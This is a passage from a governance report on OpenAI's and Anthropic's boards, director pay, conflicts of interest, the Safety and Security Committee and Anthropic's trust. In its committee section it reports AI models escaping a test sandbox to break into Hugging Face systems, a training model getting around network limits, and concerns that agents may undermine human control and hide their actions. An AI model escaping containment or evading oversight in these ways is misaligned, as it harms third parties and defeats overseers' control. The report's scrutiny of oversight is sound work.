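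The appointments of Vélez and Vince filled that gap. The OpenAI Foundation said both had led global institutions through technological and market change, and mentioned their philanthropy. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called their arrival the clearest governance signal so far that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Foundation's announcement does not mention a listing, but OpenAI had confidentially filed for one six weeks earlier. Listed companies also need an audit committee of independent directors who can read financial statements, and two bank chiefs are well qualified for that. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is the closest either man has come to a safety role. But unlike banks, which have decades of data on past losses, AI developers have very little data on the accidents that worry them most.

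Their arrival also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors must agree to a dismissal, which meant four of six before July 2026 and six of eight afterwards.

### How the balance of expertise changed

The next table groups the outside directors by the expertise that best explains why OpenAI wanted them. Some of the groupings are debatable. For example, Vélez and Vince are listed under finance, but they also run large companies.

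| Main expertise | December 2023 | December 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 | With a vote on the Group's board, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finance and economics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running large organisations | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Before the dismissal, one of the three outside directors, Helen Toner, worked on AI policy. After she left, the board had no specialist in AI risks for almost nine months, until Kolter joined. At the end of 2024, half of the outside directors had been chosen mainly for their experience running large organisations. Directors from finance gained the most seats in 2026.

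The last column matters most for decisions about products, budgets and executives' pay, because the Group's board makes them. Kolter and Christiano attend its meetings as non-voting observers. D'Angelo and Nakasone, who sit with them on the Safety and Security Committee, are full members of the Group's board and could vote in support of their views. D'Angelo and Taylor are also experienced software engineers who can follow a technical argument. But if managers and the AI safety specialists disagree about the evidence, every voting member of the Group's board will be judging a dispute outside their own field.

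### What OpenAI has paid its outside directors

The outside directors who dismissed Altman were unpaid. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 (Form 990, on which US charities report pay each year) lists no pay for any of the eight people who were outside directors that year, including Taylor and Summers. OpenAI estimated that each of them worked three hours a week. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, received $3,720. For 2022, the same return gives only the total that the nonprofit itself paid in salaries and benefits, $129,205, without naming recipients.

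OpenAI began paying its outside directors in 2024.

| Outside director | Pay in 2023 | Pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Summers | $0 | $143,702 |
| Adam D'Angelo | $0 | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor | $0 | $140,000 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Not yet a director | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | Not yet a director | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | Not yet a director | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | Not yet a director | $99,030 |
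| Zico Kolter | Not yet a director | $53,494 |

These payments total $971,226. OpenAI reported five hours of work a week, so $140,000 a year comes to about $540 an hour. The $140,000 is more cash than a typical S&P 500 company pays a director, but less than half of what the largest companies pay in cash and stock together.

OpenAI did not explain why some directors received more than others. Nakasone and Kolter joined partway through the year, which accounts for at least some of the difference. But Desmond-Hellmann, who joined in March, received as much as Taylor and D'Angelo, who served all year. Taylor received nothing extra for chairing the board, although the largest companies usually pay their chairs a substantial supplement. Without an explanation from OpenAI, it is impossible to tell whether it pays more for work on the safety committee.

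All of this money came from "related organizations", the businesses that the nonprofit controls. The nonprofit itself paid its outside directors nothing, even though OpenAI attributed all of their hours to it. A charity whose job is to restrain a business would look more independent if it paid its own directors, although ordinary companies always pay the directors who supervise them. OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million in cash at the end of 2024. The practical risk is small as long as the directors control the business, because executives could hardly stop paying people who can dismiss them.

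The return is much less informative about equity. OpenAI reported that three of the twelve people in its pay table took part in an equity arrangement in 2024. They held profits interests, which are rights to a share of any growth in the company's value after the grant. If the company were sold at its current value on the day of the grant, a profits interest would yield nothing, so a grant that later becomes very valuable can be absent from the pay figures. OpenAI left out the names and amounts, which the form calls for. The most likely three are Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the treasurer, Chris Clark, who were all current or former employees. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity, and Inside Philanthropy reports that Altman has none either. But the return does not rule out a grant to an outside director.

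OpenAI has not disclosed what OpenAI Group has paid its directors in cash or stock since the October 2025 restructuring. Altman signed the 2024 tax return in November 2025, so the 2025 return should follow around November 2026. It will cover only two months of the new structure.

A prospectus would be more useful, because US securities rules require a company going public to list each director's pay for the previous year, including the value of any stock. OpenAI's prospectus was still confidential in early November 2026. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company announced the filing in June, saying it expected the news to leak. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission review a draft in private, and the company need not publish it until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI has since delayed its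 plans. Asked in November whether it would be ready to list in 2027, Brockman replied "I think so", according to *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard.

### The directors' other business interests

Several directors run outside businesses that matter far more to them than their fees from OpenAI. Taylor's company, Sierra, sells customer service AI agents to other companies. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from business customers, Brockman said in the same interview, so the two companies increasingly sell to the same buyers. OpenAI can help or hurt Sierra when it decides which business tools to build or what to charge for access to its models. D'Angelo has had a similar conflict for longer, through Quora's chat service Poe.

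Ogunlesi's interests bear more directly on safety. Global Infrastructure Partners, which he founded and which the asset manager BlackRock bought in 2024, invests in energy and data centres. That same year, the two firms joined Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI Group, in a partnership to finance data centres for AI. OpenAI needs a great deal of power and computing. Investors in energy and data centres gain when AI developers sign large long-term contracts, and a developer that has to pay for such contracts has more reason to release its next model on time.

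Vince and Vélez run banks that have used OpenAI's models, so the Group's board could discuss terms that affect both banks as customers. Nasdaq's fixed tests would be unlikely to disqualify either man. Payments between the company and a director's employer disqualify the director only if they exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is more, and very few customers supply 5% of OpenAI's revenue. The Foundation's grants can also create conflicts. It now plans large grants for research into disease, and Desmond-Hellmann was a director of the drug company Pfizer when she joined OpenAI's board.

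OpenAI's stated procedure for such conflicts is conventional. Directors must disclose possible conflicts, and each year they fill in a disclosure form and confirm that they have followed the conflict-of-interest policy. An audit committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees the process, so its members judge their colleagues' conflicts and, in some cases, possibly their own.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the procedure works. OpenAI reported that it releases only the governance documents the law requires, and its description of the policy omits when a director must leave the room and how often anyone has done so. It also answered "no" to the form's question about business transactions with directors or companies they control. But that question concerns the nonprofit's own dealings, and a company such as Quora or Sierra would buy access to models from the for-profit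 business, so the answer does not rule out such purchases.

Recusal works well for a narrow conflict, such as a contract with Sierra, where the other directors can vote without Taylor. It is less useful when the conflict concerns OpenAI's whole strategy, because a chair who left every discussion of business products would miss much of the board's work.

### One group of people on two boards

Every Foundation director except Kolter and Christiano also has a vote on the Group's board. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in October 2025 to advance its mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance".

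The best argument for the overlap is that it gives the Foundation better information. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors knew too little about the business they controlled. Directors who sit on both boards see the Group's papers, question its executives and learn of plans before the company commits to them. A fully separate Foundation board would depend on what the Group chose to report and would have few people to check it. The nonprofit reported only one employee in 2024, a treasurer it shared with the business. By June 2026 it had hired a finance chief and a director of operations, but Inside Philanthropy reported that it was still looking for an executive director.

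Critics reply that the Foundation's main power is to appoint and replace the Group's directors, and that its directors would mostly have to use this power against themselves. AI watchdog groups have objected to the overlap, and Altman's seat on the Foundation's board has drawn some of the sharpest criticism, since he helps govern the charity that is supposed to hold his company to its mission. The information argument does not really justify his seat, because the other directors could invite him to meetings when they needed to hear from him and then vote without him.

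Under Delaware law, a director who serves on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a case about directors who sat on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary. Two of them had used the subsidiary's information to work out what the parent could afford to pay for the subsidiary's remaining shares, and had not shared the result with the subsidiary's other directors. The court suggested that the subsidiary could have avoided the problem by having independent directors negotiate for it.

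The same difficulty could arise at OpenAI if the Group wanted to issue new shares to pay for data centres. This would shrink the Foundation's percentage stake, so the Foundation ought to ask whether the growth is worth it and perhaps demand something in return. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be on both sides of that negotiation. The Foundation could leave the matter to the other two, Kolter and Christiano, but both are AI researchers, and all three of its finance specialists are among the nine.

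OpenAI answers that the charity and the company want the same thing. They have the same stated mission, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the restructuring gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources" while leaving it in control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports OpenAI's position that the Foundation's capacity to give will grow with the company's commercial success. This is true of the grants, but the argument is weaker on safety, because a charity that becomes richer when the company grows has a financial reason to avoid delay. The Foundation also holds a warrant that brings it many more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Separating the boards would not remove this incentive, because it would also affect a director who served only the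 Foundation.

The agreements with the attorneys general reduce the conflict on safety and security questions by requiring the Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide them. But directors still have to recognise that a question is about safety. A decision on next year's revenue target or a product launch date may look purely commercial and still determine how long the company spends on testing.

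OpenAI promised in October 2025 that a second Foundation director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board within a year. It met the deadline by appointing Christiano, without removing anyone from the Group's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards during 2026, raising the number of people who serve on both from seven to nine. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter needed the votes of four of his seven colleagues to pass a measure at the start of the year. He and Christiano now need four of the other nine. If OpenAI had instead moved an existing director and added nobody, the two Foundation-only directors would have needed three of the other six.

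## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano hold only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. They get most of their influence from the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In 2026, a serious security incident, two pauses in training and decisions about two new models all raised questions within the committee's remit. Its members have said almost nothing in public about what they did.

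### From advisory panel to approval right

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, and made him a member, so he was helping to judge work done under his own management. When Kolter joined that August, he sat alongside Altman, four other directors and some of OpenAI's technical experts. OpenAI (2024) described the committee's job as making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, so it could only advise.

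Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair. On 15 September the board adopted a written consent that gave the committee authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. By November 2025 it had four members, and Kolter was the only one without a seat on the board of the business.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee central to their terms for letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. The main gain was that the directors must now notify both attorneys general before weakening the committee, which they could probably have done previously without telling anyone outside OpenAI.

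### Powers and information

The California Department of Justice (2025) published its full signed agreement with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitments to Delaware more briefly. The two are very similar, but California's has more detail on how the committee's powers work.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, so its authority over OpenAI Group depends on a contract between the two organizations. California's agreement requires that contract to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards and halt a release until it gets them, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

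Neither document mentions halting a training run. The approval right covers safety and security practices in "model development", so the committee could reasonably claim a say over training, but the only power to stop that the agreements expressly mention applies to releases. This gap is important because a model can do harm while OpenAI is still training or testing it.

The Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and this rule also covers everything that members do on the committee. A member who also sits on the Group's board therefore cannot lawfully approve a risky release in order to raise the share price.

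But the rule does not require directors to choose the most cautious option. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that people benefit from having a new model sooner, or that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, could vote for an early release while considering only the mission. The director could even take revenue into account as a way to pay for the research that the mission needs.

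As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they get. This access is generous, but it covers only what managers tell the board. If managers never report a failed safeguard to the Group's directors, the agreements do not entitle Kolter to hear of it automatically.

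The committee can still ask for help, and the Foundation has a strong claim to it. The Group must provide, free of charge, any staff, technology and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore request engineers to examine a model for the committee, though they would still work for the Group and depend on its managers for their careers.

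### What observers can and cannot do

The agreements guarantee only the committee's chair a non-voting observer seat on the Group's board. OpenAI chose to give Christiano one too, so his terms could be narrower than Kolter's.

An observer can question managers before the directors vote. Because he is not a director of the Group, he does not owe its stockholders a director's duties and can concentrate on the Foundation's purpose.

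He has no vote and lacks a Delaware director's right to inspect the company's books. These limits matter less for a release, because the committee's approval right does not depend on a vote of the Group's board. They matter more for decisions made months earlier about how much computing power to devote to safety research or how quickly to train the next model.

### Who can overrule or replace the committee

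Under the contract, the Group's managers and directors should not be able to proceed without the committee's approval. The Foundation's board is in a stronger position because a board can normally change the membership of its own committees, and neither agreement gives Kolter a fixed term. If he lost the chair, his successor would also have to come from outside the Group's board, which currently means Christiano or a new appointee.

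The Foundation's board could also try to reduce the committee's powers. It would have to notify California's attorney general in advance of any material change, but the agreement does not require his consent. An attorney general who objected could go to court to enforce the agreement or the directors' charitable duties. The threat of legal action probably protects the committee better than the notice requirement does.

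If the Group refused to obey the committee, the Foundation would have to enforce the contract, and most of the Foundation's directors would be acting against a company they also direct. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The agreement with California has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. But the Foundation's right to appoint the Group's directors lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and its board can decide to give those shares up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a change that materially reduces the rights of those shares.

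The committee's approval right is not expressly tied to the Class N shares, but it would be much weaker without them because the Foundation could no longer replace Group directors who ignored it. The Foundation and the Group can also amend the contract that grants the approval right, as long as they promptly send material changes to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing.

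Under the agreement, senior managers of the OpenAI Group must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not require such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so the office may hear about safety mostly from the managers whom that committee is supposed to check.

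### Recruiting Kolter

Kolter brought OpenAI's board detailed technical knowledge of how AI models fail. His research includes early methods for building models with mathematical guarantees that small changes to their inputs will not fool them. In 2023, his team found an automated way to bypass language models' safeguards. That experience makes him well placed to question managers' claims that OpenAI's safeguards will work.

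Kolter was not a complete outsider. He attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015, according to O'Brien, and when he joined the board he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a startup specialising in AI safety and security. AI developers are natural customers for such a company. His role there would not necessarily make him less strict, but the board should have considered whether he could judge safety work that OpenAI might buy from Gray Swan.

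OpenAI's announcement emphasises Kolter's expertise but does not explain how the directors found him. His permanent post at Carnegie Mellon University probably also helped his appointment, since he does not depend on OpenAI for his career. He accepted a heavy workload for a part-time role. The committee's remit extends well beyond catastrophic risks, and Kolter has said that it includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

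### Recruiting Christiano

Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, when OpenAI faced heavy criticism over the July incident. He had worked at OpenAI and later served on Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions would strengthen its governance.

Christiano began his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) by warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results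 that outsiders can verify.

He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and that each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. Within six months, the field might advance more than it had in nearly a decade. Christiano thinks full automation could take from several months to several years, and that the evidence for such rapid progress afterwards is very uncertain.

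The second step concerns training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to make AI agents earn as much reward as they can for successful behaviour. Christiano fears that this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and conceal what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is no longer only theoretical. If developers built systems far more capable than people without solving this problem, he expects they would lose control permanently and most people could die.

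Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies an average of about 6% in each of the second and third years if nothing has gone wrong by then. He presents these figures as rough beliefs, not the output of a precise model, but they help explain why he accepted the seat. If the greatest danger may come within three years, joining a flawed institution now could do more good than waiting to help design a better one.

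The *OpenAI Report Card*, which OpenAI's critics published a year after the restructuring, suggests that the timing of Christiano's appointment made it look more like public relations than planned governance. OpenAI stood to gain from recruiting a respected safety researcher during a scandal, but it also took a risk, because his resignation would attract a lot of attention. Christiano refused to endorse the company at the start, which would make it easier for him to criticise it if he leaves, although his duty of confidentiality would limit what he could reveal.

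Neither his statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions his pay or whether he kept any equity from his years as an OpenAI employee. Both should be public, because his value as a director lies in his willingness to delay a product.

Whether Christiano's appointment fully met the one-year deadline for a second Foundation-only director depends on which agreement applies. Delaware's terms require only two such directors, including the committee's chair. Under California's agreement, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone already a director in October 2025, which would have required OpenAI to take an existing director off the Group's board. It could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts the appointment as meeting the minimum requirement,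 though its assessment of OpenAI is otherwise harsh.

### Christiano's government post

Christiano kept his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but was recused from OpenAI matters and model evaluations. Federal law generally bars government employees from working on particular matters that would affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct, so the recusals were probably at least partly unavoidable.

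The ban on evaluations is sensibly broad. If Christiano could still test Anthropic's or Google's models, he would see the secrets of OpenAI's competitors and might influence how the government judged them. General policy is harder to separate from OpenAI's business, because a technical standard for all frontier developers would affect OpenAI as much as a rule written for it alone. If "OpenAI-related" includes such standards, he can do little of the work the government employs him to do; otherwise, he can help write standards that OpenAI will have to meet.

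The announcement lists no recusals on OpenAI's side. The committee might have to decide whether OpenAI should give the government a model for testing before release, or how to respond when government evaluators find a problem. Christiano would then be judging his colleagues' work. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A federal employee may find it awkward to object to a sale to another part of the government. Christiano could recuse himself from these discussions, but the committee would lose one of its two AI specialists each time.

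The committee benefits from Christiano's knowledge of how government evaluators work, and his outside salary makes him less dependent on OpenAI's fees. But it would benefit more if he left the government post, since the recusals already prevent him from doing much of what made the post useful.

### The committee in 2026

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 that relate to the committee's responsibilities. The middle column shows who made each decision according to public accounts, which often name only the company.

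| Decision | Who decided | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| To continue the cyber tests that preceded the Hugging Face incident, June and July | OpenAI staff | None found before the incident; OpenAI later said it would oversee the investigation |
| To pause some training for two weeks and delay the largest planned run, August | OpenAI | None found |
| To restart the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI | None found |
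| To release GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | It had the final say, but no account of its decision found |
| To stop training and testing the most capable models for 11 days, September | OpenAI | None found |
| To shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | None found |

In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a history of the incident from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After a server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

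It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. If nobody did, its right to information failed to get it the information when it most needed it. If its members knew and let the tests continue, the problem was their judgment. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation, which is appropriate only if the members did not know, because otherwise they would be overseeing an inquiry into a decision they helped make.

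In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many tasks involving Astra, its next major model, stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

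Those costs are evidence that someone at OpenAI put safety ahead of the schedule, but they don't show that the outside directors did. Research executives explained the pause to the press. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements. Managers also had their own reasons to stop. Another incident would have alarmed customers and regulators, and by early September California's attorney general was investigating the first one.

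A part-time committee could not have made every such decision anyway. Under the August rules, employees should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI later built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Directors can approve the rules for these emergencies beforehand and decide afterwards whether it is safe to resume. The restart on 28 August was much better suited to their approval than the pause, but no public account shows whether they approved it.

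The release of Astra is the clearest test, because it falls within the committee's express powers. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, as Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relaying a report by TechCrunch. Its members must therefore have approved Astra or chosen not to stop it.

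The committee may have had no settled standard for judging Astra's release. OpenAI was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release, before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without making that update, and argued that the company was improvising safeguards. The committee could still have imposed strict conditions, since its powers do not depend on the framework. Kolter was the committee's only AI safety specialist until Christiano joined, after the release had begun.

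On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirmed that the company had held the model back.

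A strong committee would have wanted the shelving, but the shelving does not show that the committee was strong. Managers who see a model fail their own tests may cancel the release before any director has to object. Some may do so because they expect the committee to refuse, in which case the committee influences the decision without having to act. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from managers acting on their own caution. OpenAI's November account is also vague about the committee's role: an internal group of staff may review decisions about risk, and the committee may oversee them.

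### Is the power real?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, telling O'Brien that its proceedings were confidential.

He answered in May 2026, under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain reports that he described no pushback from the company. His testimony that OpenAI waited when outside directors asked it to is the best evidence that the committee has real power, and it contradicts the strongest version of Weissman's claim.

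In his testimony, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence than a two-month wait that let a rival launch first. The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its members asked only for delays that managers could easily accept.

The committee may also lack the time and staff to do its job. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. If OpenAI's 2024 estimate of five hours a week for each outside director still holds, four committee members together spend about 20 hours a week on all their board duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff, but warned that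 the commitments might be "just the words on paper".

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to reassure critics when he testified at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that it was a grantmaking organisation and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation does not need its own research laboratory, but he did not mention in his answer that the committee needs people who can check the business's claims.

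The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff, who then wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and maintained that they had worked within the company's norms. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right, the committee is now less likely to hear about problems than it was when it gained a second specialist.

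The letter also raises a problem that a veto over releases cannot easily solve. Researchers can currently detect some dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Korbak had been investigating why this had become harder with Astra-class models. Early training decisions may affect how readable that reasoning is, and reversing them once the model is ready for release could mean repeating months of expensive work. A committee that first examines the model at its final review will be under great pressure to accept it.

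Even critics of the restructuring saw value in the committee's legal position. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. On the evidence so far, the committee can delay a release and has done so. There is no comparable evidence that it has changed how OpenAI trains its models, or that it could win a dispute with managers determined to proceed.

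Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of why a model failed could help attackers, and managers may speak more frankly in private. Neither reason justifies withholding the contract that defines the committee's approval right or a yearly count of the releases it has delayed. OpenAI could easily include both in the annual report on progress toward its mission that its agreement with California already requires it to publish. This would give the public some of the verifiable evidence that Christiano asked people to use in judging OpenAI.

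Outside assessors may give the committee another source of information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin examining its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They would help the committee most if they could report bad news to it directly rather than through the managers whose work they examined.

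## The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors but do not sit on the board themselves. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business it controls. Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's trust since 2023, and five of them have left. The trust has not had its full five trustees since December 2023, although Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

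### Why Anthropic separated trustees from directors

Anthropic's case for the trust starts with the risks its models create for the public. Customers, employees and suppliers can negotiate prices and terms that reflect how the company affects them, but members of the public have no contract with Anthropic, so they cannot demand compensation for these risks. Economists call such effects externalities, and Anthropic expects AI to produce unprecedentedly large ones, from national security risks to threats to humanity. Anthropic has less trust in a board that answers only to stockholders when these externalities are larger.

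The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and dismiss four of the seven directors. Trustees who gain nothing from a reckless release could therefore dismiss a director who approves it.

Anthropic could have put safety specialists directly on its board. Keeping the trustees separate from the board lets the company recruit experienced executives as directors on ordinary terms, including stock, while people without a financial stake decide whether those directors stay. The trustees also don't have to oversee themselves, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors may have to.

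The disadvantage is that trustees are likely to know less about the company than directors do. They advise the board and Anthropic's leaders, and the company must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. But Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not mention any right for trustees to see the board's papers, a right Zico Kolter has with OpenAI's board. Trustees may have the power to dismiss a director for a bad decision without having the information to recognise one.

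The idea for the trust dates to 2021, when Anthropic's early investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and improve it. Some of those lawyers explained the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

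Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances this aim against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects, so they have no mandate to pursue safety regardless of those interests.

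In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. People who lost money because a trustee was too strict could therefore sue, but members of the public cannot, so trustees have less to fear from being too lenient.

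### How trustees gain and lose their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees for one-year terms, and the trustees have since filled the seats themselves. In recent announcements, Anthropic says the trustees consult the company when choosing new ones. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but trustees who want to work well with managers would probably hesitate to appoint someone the managers strongly opposed.

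The trustees fill the trust's seats themselves, so whether a trustee stays on after a one-year term depends mainly on the other trustees. This protects trustees better against pressure from Anthropic, because such short terms would make them very insecure if the company decided on renewals. But it also allows a small group with similar views to keep choosing people like themselves.

The 2023 announcement did not describe a way to remove a trustee mid-term. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, though someone with the right to enforce the trust would normally have to ask it to. Nothing public suggests that anyone has tried.

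The next table compares the 2023 announcement with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026, and with press accounts of the prospectus and its November revision. The last row relies on *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| | 2023 announcement | 2026 prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trustees | Five | Five intended, four in office in late October |
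| Directors the trust elects | A growing number, reaching a majority within four years | A majority |
| Trustees' expertise | AI safety, national security, public policy, social enterprise | The same four fields |
| Trustees' finances | No financial interest in Anthropic | $400,000 a year in cash and a ban on holding shares |
| Main counterweight to the trust | A board seat for recent investors | A share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of general votes |
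| Who can overrule the trustees | A large enough supermajority of stockholders | The co-founders, acting with employees |

The trust's purpose and the intended mix of trustees hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The main change was in who could check the trust's power. In 2023 Anthropic was reassuring its investors that the trustees would not ignore them, but by 2026 it had given its own founders the strongest check on the trust.

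### Nine trustees in three and a half years

Neil Buddy Shah has been a trustee and chair since June 2023, according to Financial Express. The table uses June 2023 as the assumed start month for the other four original trustees, and counts service up to the listing on 19 November 2026.

| Trustee | Main job when appointed | Joined | Left | Time served | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
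| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | June 2023 | December 2023 | 6 months | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | June 2023 | April 2024 | 10 months | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | June 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months | End of term |
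| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US | June 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | June 2023 | | 3 years 5 months | |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | | 1 year 5 months | |
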